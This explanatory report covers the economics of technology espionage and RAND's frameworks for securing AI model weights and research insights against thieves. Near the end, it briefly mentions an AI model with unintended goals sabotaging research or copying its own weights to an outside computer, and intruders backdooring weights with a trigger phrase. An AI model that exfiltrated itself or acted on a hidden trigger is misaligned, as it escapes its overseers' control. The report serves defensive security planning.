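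Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match items to 16 industries. About two-thirds of the items they could match concerned computers and electronics. They then asked whether an industry that received more items over three years caught up faster with its West German counterpart over the next three. Their measure was total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In the working paper, the central result is

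change in the log productivity gap = −0.049 × (items per million euros of output) + other factors.

The other factors include patent applications (a stand-in for ordinary research), the initial gap, and fixed differences between industries and between years. An increase of one standard deviation (1.4 items per million euros) narrowed the gap by about 6.9 percentage points, or 7.3 in the published version, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022).

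This link could exist even if spying brought no benefit, for instance if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. The economists therefore estimated the effect using only the flow of information predicted by informants already in place in 1970, and again using changes that followed when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave a larger effect. They also found no link between the stolen information and the productivity of 18 other countries relative to West Germany. Sixteen industries are a small sample, but these checks make coincidence an unlikely explanation.

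Glitz and Meyersson estimate that, without the espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as a productivity gain of about 15 per cent, and puts the return at roughly €10 billion a year. Despite this large gain, East Germany remained far behind. The working paper's figures imply that East German industry was about 35 per cent as productive as West German industry in 1989. Based on the 13.3 per cent estimate, it would have been about 30 per cent as productive without the espionage.

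East Germany's theft of technology did not measurably slow West German productivity growth, because the two countries' companies hardly competed. Estimating West Germany's losses would therefore have been almost no help in working out what East Germany gained.

Most of the gain came from a few items. Stasi evaluators gave the grade "very valuable" to only 2.8 per cent of the items they assessed, and these had by far the largest effect. Items with low grades also appeared to help, which suggests that the grades or the estimates were imprecise. Industries already close to West German standards benefited most, while those furthest behind showed no clear benefit, presumably because their engineers could do less with what they received.

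Espionage also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the effect on productivity. In the working paper, the same 1.4-item increase was associated with about 0.16 fewer East German patent applications per million euros of output, compared with an average of about 0.31. Part of the reduction may have been a sensible saving, since East Germany didn't need to redevelop technology the Stasi had already obtained. But doing less research can also leave a country with fewer people able to develop the next product. In electronics, the Stasi's main target, West German industry was 376 per cent more productive than East Germany's in 1972 and 416 per cent more productive in 1989. The economists estimate that the 1989 gap would have been 562 per cent without espionage. In an interview excerpted by OODA Loop, Meyersson described espionage as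 a way to keep up rather than a strategy for becoming a world leader.

Some historians rate the espionage less highly. According to Georgia Tech, Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's databases for more than a decade, welcomed the study but had argued that the espionage ultimately failed. Zatlin, in *Out of Sight*, uses the case of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies, to argue that the Stasi was much better at observing than at understanding what it observed. Both criticisms are compatible with the statistics. A programme can waste most of its effort and still pay for itself if a few items are valuable enough, and this one was cheap. The last head of East German foreign intelligence put its operating budget in the late 1980s at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year, which excludes the cost of the research that the espionage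 displaced.

The result may not carry over to China today. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* notes that East Germany had a planned economy and faced an extensive trade embargo, and that spying has changed. Ciuriak and Ptashkina treat the East German gain as an upper bound, because the country had inherited Germany's industrial knowledge and could therefore use what it stole unusually well. Chinese companies can also buy, license or read about a lot of technology that East German ones could not, which reduces what theft adds.

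### Know-how that is hard to write down

Engineers know many things they have never written down, such as which step in a process tends to go wrong and what to adjust when it does. Scholars call this tacit knowledge. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that tacit knowledge protects advanced weapons from copying. It rejects the common view that a latecomer has an "advantage of backwardness" because it can use the leader's research without paying for it.

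Before the First World War, Germany quickly built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. Modern weapons are far more complex. By Gilli and Gilli's count, a fighter's software grew from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to more than five million in the F-35. The parts also have to work together almost perfectly. Replying to a critic in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they noted that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine. At that risk per flight, 100 aircraft each flying 200 times a year would have 20 engine failures a year. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quoted the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." A blueprint, for example, gives the shape of a turbine blade but not what the maker learned from years of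 failed castings about how to produce it reliably.

In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), the critic argued that governments would not need export controls if complexity alone stopped technology from spreading. The critic added that patents and other intellectual property rights also hold China back, and that countries acquire a lot of advanced technology through the arms trade. The export control argument is suggestive but not decisive, since governments may keep controls they do not need. USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* credited the improvement in Chinese weapons mainly to better manufacturing and to foreign technology, some of it obtained by espionage. That fits the East German finding that stolen technology helps most where local industry can already use it.

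Events since 2019 have also weakened the argument somewhat. China's J-20 stealth fighter, which first flew in 2011 with Russian engines, now uses Chinese ones. The switch took about a decade, so Gilli and Gilli were right that copying is slow, but a determined state can eventually succeed at it.

A state that lacks the know-how to use stolen technology can hire people who have it, as Sinovel hired Dejan Karabasevic to adapt AMSC's software to its turbines. It can also take a finished machine, which contains some of the maker's know-how even if the thief doesn't understand it. Soviet military researchers used about half of the foreign hardware they received but only a fifth of the documents.

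### Weights work at once but age quickly

Model weights resemble a finished machine, except that a thief can copy them endlessly. They give the thief "immediate, deployable capability", as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put it in their RAND study. The thief can also train the model further for its own purposes, and the developer cannot see what the thief is doing.

Running a single copy of a stolen model requires few chips. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits in the combined memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. In practice it needs more, but an intelligence agency that wanted a model for a small team of hackers could easily get enough chips.

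A thief would need many chips to serve a whole economy with a stolen model. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, or two trillion for a model that uses a trillion weights at a time. A chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at a tenth of its peak speed, would produce about 50 tokens a second. If a million people each used 100,000 tokens a day, far fewer than long programming tasks use, the thief would need about 23,000 such chips. American export controls restrict China's supply of the best chips, so each one that runs a stolen model is unavailable for training a Chinese one.

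A stolen model also falls behind quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that each year, better methods have roughly tripled what developers get from the same compute, while the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold. Effective compute, which accounts for both, therefore grows about fifteenfold a year. After six months, the newest models would have nearly four times the effective compute of the stolen one, and after a year, fifteen times. The stolen model could still do everything it did before, but competitors would have better models.

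For most purposes, the best open-weight models limit what stolen weights are worth. They are only months behind the strongest released models, and most of the leading ones are Chinese. If the lag is six months, weights stolen on the day of release are better than the free alternative for about half a year, and weights stolen before release keep their advantage for longer. An ordinary commercial model is therefore worth relatively little to China, but half a year could matter a great deal if the model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Hackers could use it against networks whose owners do not yet have anything comparable to defend them.

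### What a stolen year of progress is worth

A stolen algorithmic insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, although it does not provide a trained model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. A developer who had stolen the technique before its publication could have made each of its later models much more useful.

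The RAND study reports that, among language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. A thief that obtains *m* months of progress can therefore multiply the value of its training compute by

2^(m/8).

A full year's improvements multiply what the same chips can do by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The training run described earlier, with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, would take 20,000 chips five weeks. With another year's improvements, the same chips could produce an equally good model in about 12 days, or do in five weeks what would otherwise require about 57,000 chips. A state that spent $1 billion on training compute would get what would otherwise have cost $2.8 billion.

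This is close to an upper limit, because the rate covers all progress, including techniques that developers published, such as the transformer, the design that underlies modern language models. A thief is also unlikely to get everything that remains secret. If half of a year's progress is already public and the thief obtains half of the rest, it gains three months' worth. That multiplies its compute by 1.3, which is still like adding 6,000 chips to a cluster of 20,000. The rate is also uncertain. The 2024 study behind it, by Anson Ho and colleagues, gave a range of roughly five to 14 months for each halving, so a year's progress could multiply compute by anything from 1.8 to 5.3.

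How long the gain lasts depends on the thief's own researchers. If they can build on what they receive as fast as the leader does, one theft could move them permanently closer to the frontier. If they mostly follow the leader's published work, the advantage lasts only until they would have learned the same techniques anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some insights are valuable for only weeks and others for years.

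| | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate gain | A working model | None, until the thief applies them |
| What the thief must supply | Chips to run the model | Chips for training, data and skilled engineers |
| How long the advantage lasts | Usually months | Weeks to years |
| Who gains most | A state with an urgent use, or one that cannot train a comparable model | A state with strong AI companies of its own |

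Tacit knowledge protects AI insights less than it protects jet engines. Some insights can be explained in a short conversation, and engineers can test a new training method on a small model within days, whereas an engine part may take months to make and test. A complete training system is harder to copy than a single insight, because it may contain tens of thousands of lines of code that its builders adapted to particular chips. For example, Google's methods for its own processors would need a lot of work to be useful on Chinese ones.

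China has engineers who can do that work, and its developers are close enough to the frontier to benefit as East Germany's stronger industries did. A steady supply of insights would therefore probably be worth more to China than one copy of a model, unless the model had a dangerous ability that no open-weight model could match. China's shortage of chips makes efficient methods especially attractive, because the country cannot simply buy more computing power. The shortage also limits the gain, since a multiplier of 2.8 adds less to a small stock of chips than to a large one.

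## Protecting model weights

A model can have a trillion weights, far too many to memorise, so anyone who steals them has to move a very large file out of a secured system. Most of the strongest defences exploit that fact. Current thinking about these defences builds on the framework in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The report lists ways to steal weights, sorts attackers into five classes, and describes five levels of protection, each meant to stop one class and every class below it.

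### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities (OC). They describe single operations by the people, time and money behind them.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, for weeks | Up to $10,000 |
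| OC3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, for years | Up to $1 billion |

The same agency can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5.

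OC3 includes both insiders and criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though most insiders have little money and no hacking skills. The category fits someone like Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files by himself. If an intelligence service has recruited the insider, the operation belongs in OC4 or OC5, because the service adds money, technical help and patience.

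### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

RAND identified 38 methods of attack in nine categories. The table gives one example from each category, with its feasibility score. A score of 1 means an operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent.

| Category | Vectors | Example | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
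| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Finding and using a flaw unknown to the software's makers | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising logins | 4 | Tricking staff into giving access | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Exploiting weak encryption or authentication | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Working out the weights from a model's outputs | 1 | 2 | 3 |
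| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Getting digital access to a network with no outside connection | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking the physical protection of a chip or device | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising services or equipment that the developer uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or persuading an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Nevo and colleagues asked the experts for scores, showed them provisional results, and then held workshops to debate them. The final scores are rough averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and they agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about state attackers. Many of the national-security experts said that the great majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so the experts with the best evidence could not share it.

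The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic security, plus the specific defence the attack is meant to defeat. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. A score of 5 for tricking staff therefore does not mean that a criminal gang has an 80 per cent chance of stealing a model.

However, each score covers a single operation, and a state can try again. If an OC4 agency has a 30 per cent chance of getting into an isolated network and makes ten independent attempts, it has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Real attempts on one company are not independent, because a method that failed once will often fail again, but repeated attempts still improve the agency's chances.

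In RAND's table, nine of the 38 attack methods score 1 for every attacker below OC4 and higher for some state operations. (RAND's text puts the number at eight in one place and about a dozen in another.) The nine include getting a trained agent hired, reading signals that leak from hardware, and armed break-ins. A company that plans only for criminals could reasonably ignore all of them.

### Five levels of protection

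Each security level (SL) includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Two-factor login, access according to role, access logs, software updates within two weeks |
| SL2 | OC2 | Weights kept only on servers, strong encryption in storage, physical login keys, logs of all sensitive actions, break-in tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | OC3, including insiders | A few centrally managed copies, interfaces that resist copying, approval by more than one person, repeated screening of staff with access, supplier checks |
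| SL4 | OC4 | Weights on physically separate machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, no phones or laptops nearby, a security team of about 100 |
| SL5 | OC5 | Completely isolated networks or purpose-built secure hardware, supervised access for everyone, armed guards, only highly trusted suppliers |

From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 needs two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If an attacker had a one-in-three chance of getting through any given layer, the chance of getting through them all would be one in nine with two layers, one in 81 with four and one in 6,561 with eight. These figures assume the layers are independent. If one administrator controls three of them, or all three contain the same faulty component, those three give little more protection than one.

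RAND thought developers could take most of the urgent steps within about a year, including cutting the number of copies of the weights, hardening the interfaces and starting insider-threat programmes. It expected some of the defences needed against the best attackers to take perhaps five years: physical limits on bandwidth, hardware that uses the weights without releasing them, and completely isolated networks for training and research. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national-security agencies.

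The higher levels are also the most disputed. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL1 and SL2 mostly collect practices that organisations have tested for years. No public test has shown that the SL4 and SL5 measures can keep out a determined state, so those levels are better read as informed designs.

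### Fewer copies and narrower interfaces

A thief needs only the least protected copy of a model, so the simplest defence is to keep fewer copies. At SL3, researchers can no longer make extra copies for convenience, and setting up a new one requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. This prevents weights from being forgotten on poorly protected machines. It also gives researchers less flexibility, and the number of copies can only be cut so far, because a developer that serves customers from many data centres needs the weights in all of them.

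Training creates more copies, because during a long run the developer regularly saves the unfinished weights as checkpoints so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and that existing standards do not cover access to checkpoints well enough. A checkpoint from the last day of training is almost the finished model, though an early one may be nearly worthless to a thief.

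Most employees need a model's answers, not its weights, so an interface can accept and return text without letting anyone read the weights. For researchers who train a model further, RAND suggests an interface that takes their inputs and corrections and returns only the results they need. The design has to be strict, because even a function that reveals one weight per call could expose the whole model if a program called it a trillion times.

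Narrow interfaces are a good defence against an insider like Ding, who could copy anything his job allowed him to open. They most hinder interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, because much of their software assumes full access to the weights. RAND would let up to 50 people work freely in an isolated room, and up to 100 run their own code on machines that limit how much data comes out. Some of its experts wanted to limit all access to the weights to far fewer people, in the low tens. Others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or impractical.

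Distillation uses only a model's ordinary answers, so no interface stops it. Researchers have also shown that carefully chosen queries can reveal a small part of a commercial model's weights. Extracting all of a frontier model's weights that way would be much harder.

### Limits on outgoing data

A cable that carries little data will slow down a thief who has defeated every other control. The time needed to remove a file is

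time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second.

A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight, or half that at four bits per weight.

| Limit on outgoing data | One byte per weight | Four bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 143 years |

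An attacker could copy out the whole model in about a day at 100 megabits a second, but would need three months at one megabit, which gives the security team longer to notice. The lowest limit is RAND's example for a machine on which researchers may run any code. For SL4, RAND suggests that all connections together should release no more than about 5 per cent of the weights' size in a year, with the limit built into the hardware so that malicious software cannot raise it.

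Compression weakens all these limits. A model often works reasonably well after its developer or a thief reduces each weight to four bits. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. A quarter of the four-bit version is 125 gigabytes, which a thief could transfer in less than 12 days at one megabit a second. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the full file.

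A tight limit on outgoing data is much harder to impose on a commercial service. If a million people each receive 100,000 tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, the service sends out 400 gigabytes a day, or about 37 megabits a second. At that rate, a thief could copy the one-terabyte model in two and a half days. The developer could divide the service among 100 sites, each with its own copy of the model and a limit of 0.37 megabits a second. Taking the model from one site would then require about 250 days, but a thief could go faster by breaking into several sites and taking a different piece from each. A service that generates images or video would need a much higher limit than one that generates only text.

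RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. How disruptive a limit is depends largely on the machine, since a research computer that returns charts and test scores can keep working under a limit that would shut down a public service.

Developers can also monitor the traffic for anything unusual, but the Foundation for American Innovation doubts that ordinary monitoring tools can keep up with the volume of data in AI systems. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, stopping 20,000 chips for a day to investigate an alarm would cost $960,000, so managers may be reluctant to listen to a security team that raises false alarms. The main advantage of a physical limit over monitoring is that it works even if no one notices the theft.

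### Encryption during use

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Someone who controls the computer at that moment may be able to copy them. Confidential computing addresses this risk by decrypting the weights inside a protected part of the chip, which also holds the key. The rest of the computer sees only encrypted data. The chip runs only approved code and can prove this to another machine before receiving the weights.

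Confidential computing matters most when a developer runs its models on a cloud company's machines, because it would prevent that company's administrators from reading the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, although in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips.

Hardware protection for model weights still has gaps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the security of the computer's main processor, and that vendors do not claim their commercial products resist physical attack. Current chips also cannot stop someone from combining several permitted operations in a way that leaks data. Fixing this requires hardware changes that take years, so developers have to persuade chipmakers while a new chip is still being designed. Even a perfect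 chip would not protect the weights if a developer approved code designed to leak them.

### Two-person rules and supply-chain checks

Under a two-person rule, one corrupt employee cannot copy the weights or change the code that protects them without a second person's approval. The rule also helps against hackers, who would have to take over two accounts. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before such changes take effect, so an intruder with several stolen accounts cannot propose and approve a change overnight.

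The main drawback of a two-person rule is that urgent repairs have to wait. The rule can fail if the software has an emergency override, if the two people conspire, or if the second person approves everything without looking. Rotating the pairs makes a conspiracy harder. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting the cryptographic keys between people, so that no one person has the information needed to unlock the weights.

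A developer also has to trust the companies that supply its chips, software, maintenance and air conditioning. RAND gives attacks through services and equipment a score of 4 for criminal groups and 5 for states, among the highest for any method. At SL3, suppliers whose staff or products could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer. At SL4, the developer reviews every program before allowing it on machines with access. RAND doubts that popular AI software would pass such a review, because it relies on so much code written by other people. The developer would have to secure all of that code or write its own replacement, at great expense.

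Checking where software came from helps protect against an impostor who substitutes a tampered version. It doesn't help if the genuine supplier, or someone acting secretly within it, inserted the malicious code. SL5 therefore restricts developers to components that they make themselves or that a very reliable source recommends, which leaves few companies to choose from.

### Isolated networks

A remote hacker cannot log in directly to an isolated, or air-gapped, network. RAND estimates that OC4 attackers have a 20 to 40 per cent chance of getting digital access to one. The estimate rises to 60 to 80 per cent for OC5, because a top-priority operation can use tampered equipment, a recruited employee or signals that leak through the walls.

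People still carry things in and out of isolated networks. Peter Williams took code out of Trenchant's. RAND therefore combines isolation with guards, bans on personal devices and hardware inspections. At SL5, several people must approve anything that leaves the network, including paper, and the total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. For a one-terabyte model, that is 12 times the limit RAND suggests for SL4's network connections, so the people checking each transfer must provide much of the protection.

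Isolation has the greatest drawback of these measures, because a completely isolated model cannot serve customers. For public services, RAND proposes a sealed device that would hold the weights and use them to answer questions, but be physically unable to release them. Banks and other organisations already guard cryptographic keys with similar devices, but a key is tiny, while a frontier model needs many powerful chips working together. RAND knew of no existing version for AI.

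### Which levels would have stopped the known thefts

Most publicly recorded cases involved material other than model weights, so the comparison below gives the security level that would probably have stopped a similar attempt to take weights.

| Case | Level | Relevant measure |
|---|---|---|
| Russian hackers guess the password of an old Microsoft account | SL2 | Strong passwords and physical login keys |
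| Dejan Karabasevic downloads AMSC's source code | SL3 | No direct access to the file, and alerts for unusual transfers |
| Ding copies Google's documents | SL3 | Narrow interfaces and an insider-threat programme |
| Hackers allegedly reach companies through their IT providers | SL3 | Suppliers as secure as the developer |
| A customer's employee leaks a Mistral model | SL4 | No access to weights for outside parties |
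| Williams copies code to a portable drive | SL4 | No devices near the weights, and no solitary access |

State hackers do not always need a state's resources. In the Microsoft case, they used a method available to an amateur. Better passwords would have stopped that attempt, but SL2 would probably not have stopped the agency behind it from trying another method.

Ding's case also shows a limit of the framework. SL3 would have kept him away from the weights, but he took chip designs and software documents, which engineers have to read to do their jobs. RAND deliberately excluded such material from its 2024 report, and its later study defines a separate set of security levels for algorithmic insights.

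SL3 is defined as security that should stop insiders, but Williams was an unusual insider because he ran the inquiry into his own leak. At SL4, RAND requires instructions for reporting suspicions outside the company, for instance to the FBI, if a senior official may be involved. This rule might have helped Trenchant's staff expose him sooner, but only if one of them had suspected him.

### The work towards SL5

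How far developers still have to go is uncertain. In the talk *Security*, the head of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The task force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It has brought together more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, chip suppliers and data-centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. MATS, a research training programme, says its chief executive's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

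The first draft of the task force's standard, published in March 2026, concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves" inside a larger isolated network. Each enclave occupies one building, runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, and has a physical limit on outgoing data. Researchers and the AI models that help them can try out unfinished code in the larger network, where they have no direct access to the weights. Rooms in the network have no windows or wireless devices, shielding keeps radio signals in, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

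Thiergart and colleagues designed this mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would get most of a model's value from internal use, so it would not have to send answers to millions of customers. That avoids the bandwidth problem, but only for models the company is willing to keep off the market. A developer that depends on sales might isolate its newest model and sell an older one, but it would lose some revenue whenever competitors sold their best models.

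The enclaves may also restrict how developers train models. Some training runs use chips in several places, and these chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, any data above the bandwidth limit would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks. The draft acknowledges that this could make such training infeasible, and leaves open whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be secure enough against a state.

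Another unresolved question is whether companies can do this alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that they cannot, because SL5 needs secure government sites and help from counterintelligence agencies, and because the market does not reward spending on national security. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also calls for a national effort. The argument about sites seems weaker than the one about counterintelligence. A company with enough money and time can build a shielded room, but a government may know that a foreign service is approaching a developer's staff, which no private background check would reveal. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough.

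Model weights also need protection against tampering. An intruder could alter them without stealing them, so that the model behaves badly when its input contains a particular phrase. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes extending RAND's levels to this kind of tampering. Limiting outgoing data does not protect against it, but two-person approval and signed code help against both tampering and theft.

### Attackers with AI

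RAND classifies attackers by their people, skills and money, and AI makes skilled labour cheaper. Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly dangerous. In RAND's table, OC4 operations have ten times the people and budget of OC3 operations. If AI agents made hacking ten times cheaper, a criminal group with $1 million could do digital work that used to need $10 million, and SL3 might no longer be enough to stop it. The gap between OC4 and OC5 would be harder to close, because OC5 has 100 times the budget.

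AI cannot give a criminal group a state's legal protection at home, its access to telephone networks, or an agent whom its intelligence service trained for years before a developer hired him. AI should therefore help such groups most with attacks that use software flaws and stolen logins, and less with break-ins and long-term recruitment. RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and those for digital attacks are probably now too low. RAND marked tricking staff, guessing passwords and all the AI-specific methods as likely to change quickly.

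Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws in their own software before an attacker finds them. This should help most where there is little code to check, as in a weight enclave, and least in a large office network full of old programs. This difference gives developers a reason to move the weights off ordinary company systems before they can afford the rest of SL4.

An AI model may itself become an insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues consider whether a model with unintended goals might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights to an outside computer. Signed code and bandwidth limits would hinder the model much as they would a human thief, but the draft standard contains no measures designed specifically for that threat.

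## Protecting research methods and vetting the people who know them

An algorithmic insight can be short enough to explain in a conversation, unlike a file of model weights. A July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends RAND's levels of protection from weights to research methods. Much of its advice concerns people, since a researcher who knows a secret still knows it after leaving the office.

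### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

A developer's researchers might discover that a model learns more from the same compute when the best training text comes last, in a particular mixture. The recipe would then exist in the researchers' memories, in the code that controls what the training system loads and when, and in documents such as the original proposal memo, charts of failed experiments and messages in which colleagues argued about it.

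RAND lists several properties that determine how hard such an insight is to protect, including its size. The idea behind the recipe takes a sentence to explain and the exact mixture perhaps a page, while the software that sorts the text may run to tens of thousands of lines. A thief with good engineers could do a lot with the page alone. The page is about three kilobytes, so copying it would take 27 seconds under the limit of 400 kilobytes an hour that would make stealing model weights take centuries.

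In RAND's list, "access" means the number of people who need the insight for their work. For the recipe, they include its inventors, the engineers who run the training and some of those who prepare the data. If each person had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10 per cent with ten people (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 63 per cent with 100.

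The kind of theft that works depends on where a research method is kept. A hacker can copy code, a visitor can photograph a memo on a screen, and a friendly stranger at a conference can get a researcher talking. Methods also differ in observability, which is how much outsiders can work out from the finished product. Customers could not easily tell in what order a model was trained on its text, but the idea of a reasoning model was obvious to anyone who used one.

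The other two properties RAND lists, transferability and shelf life, affect how much a thief would want the recipe. The recipe is transferable if it also works on other companies' models and chips. Its shelf life ends when competitors discover it themselves or something better replaces it.

Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. Participants in RAND's study pointed out that the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

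### What RAND's experts thought

The study draws on 20 experts, ten who attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who took part remotely. RAND interviewed eight experts individually. The resulting list of 44 methods of attack keeps the 38 from the study of weights and adds six: drawing secrets out of people in conversation, exploiting former employees, watching from outside a building, planting recorders inside it, reading screens over someone's shoulder, and corrupting training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

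OpenAI found a recorder in an executive conference room a few months after RAND published the list. It disclosed the discovery in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The recorder was behind the television, wrapped in toilet paper, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). The device alone does not reveal whether a state, a competitor or an employee planted it. Researchers cited in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) said AI companies needed tighter controls on what employees can reach. Such controls would help only if an insider was involved.

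According to RAND, the experts rated human routes highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. But the methods the study lists as open to everyone depend mostly on the defender's mistakes: exposed passwords, badly configured systems, staff who fall for a trick and former employees who talk. An amateur can exploit these. Training an agent and getting a developer to hire him is far harder, so the finding should not be read as covering every kind of espionage.

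The sample also limits what the ratings can show. RAND lists only one participant as an expert in AI research and one in AI safety, the two fields whose members would best know the drawbacks of the defences. The experts gave yes-or-no answers about feasibility, which RAND converted to a five-point scale. An attack that everyone considered barely feasible would therefore get the top score. The study does not print the scores, so readers cannot see how close the votes were.

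Some of the findings have outside support. RAND cites a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute in which testers walked around the offices of 46 companies trying to read sensitive information from screens and desks, and succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts. 3M, which sells privacy filters for screens, sponsored the experiment, but the result is hard to dismiss entirely.

### From need-to-know to separate buildings

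RAND's insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing information so that each person and system holds only the part it needs. RAND illustrates the levels with a training recipe like the one above. A colleague who chooses training data needs to know how the recipe's results depend on that data.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | How the developer divides information | What the colleague receives |
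|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | No divisions: any employee who logs in can read anything | The whole recipe |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it, as a matter of custom | A summary, if the team's leader agrees |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Named compartments with access lists, separate confidentiality agreements and monitored transfers | A summary without the techniques, through a channel that logs it |
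| ISL4 | State agencies on ordinary operations | Separate encryption keys, and software that tracks copies | A summary that two people approved, marked so that a leak points to her |
| ISL5 | The most capable states on top priorities | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | A summary on a hand-carried drive, from people whose names she does not know |

At ISL1, a thief who took over the colleague's account would get the recipe. At ISL4, even a thief who controlled every server her team used would learn only what the summary contained.

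A researcher confined to one compartment learns less and waits longer. If the next improvement depends on combining the training recipe with something she knows about the data, nobody may have both pieces of information. RAND acknowledges that the ISL5 ban on working in more than one top compartment is particularly hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from different areas.

AI programming assistants can undo these divisions. An assistant that can read all of a company's code may reveal part of its secret methods to a programmer who isn't allowed to see them. A developer can avoid this by limiting each assistant to the code its user can access, though this makes the assistant less useful. At ISL4 and above, RAND also bars assistants that send code to an outside company.

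The insight levels build on the levels for weights, so a developer that has not reached SL3 has not reached ISL3. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic below RAND's level 3.

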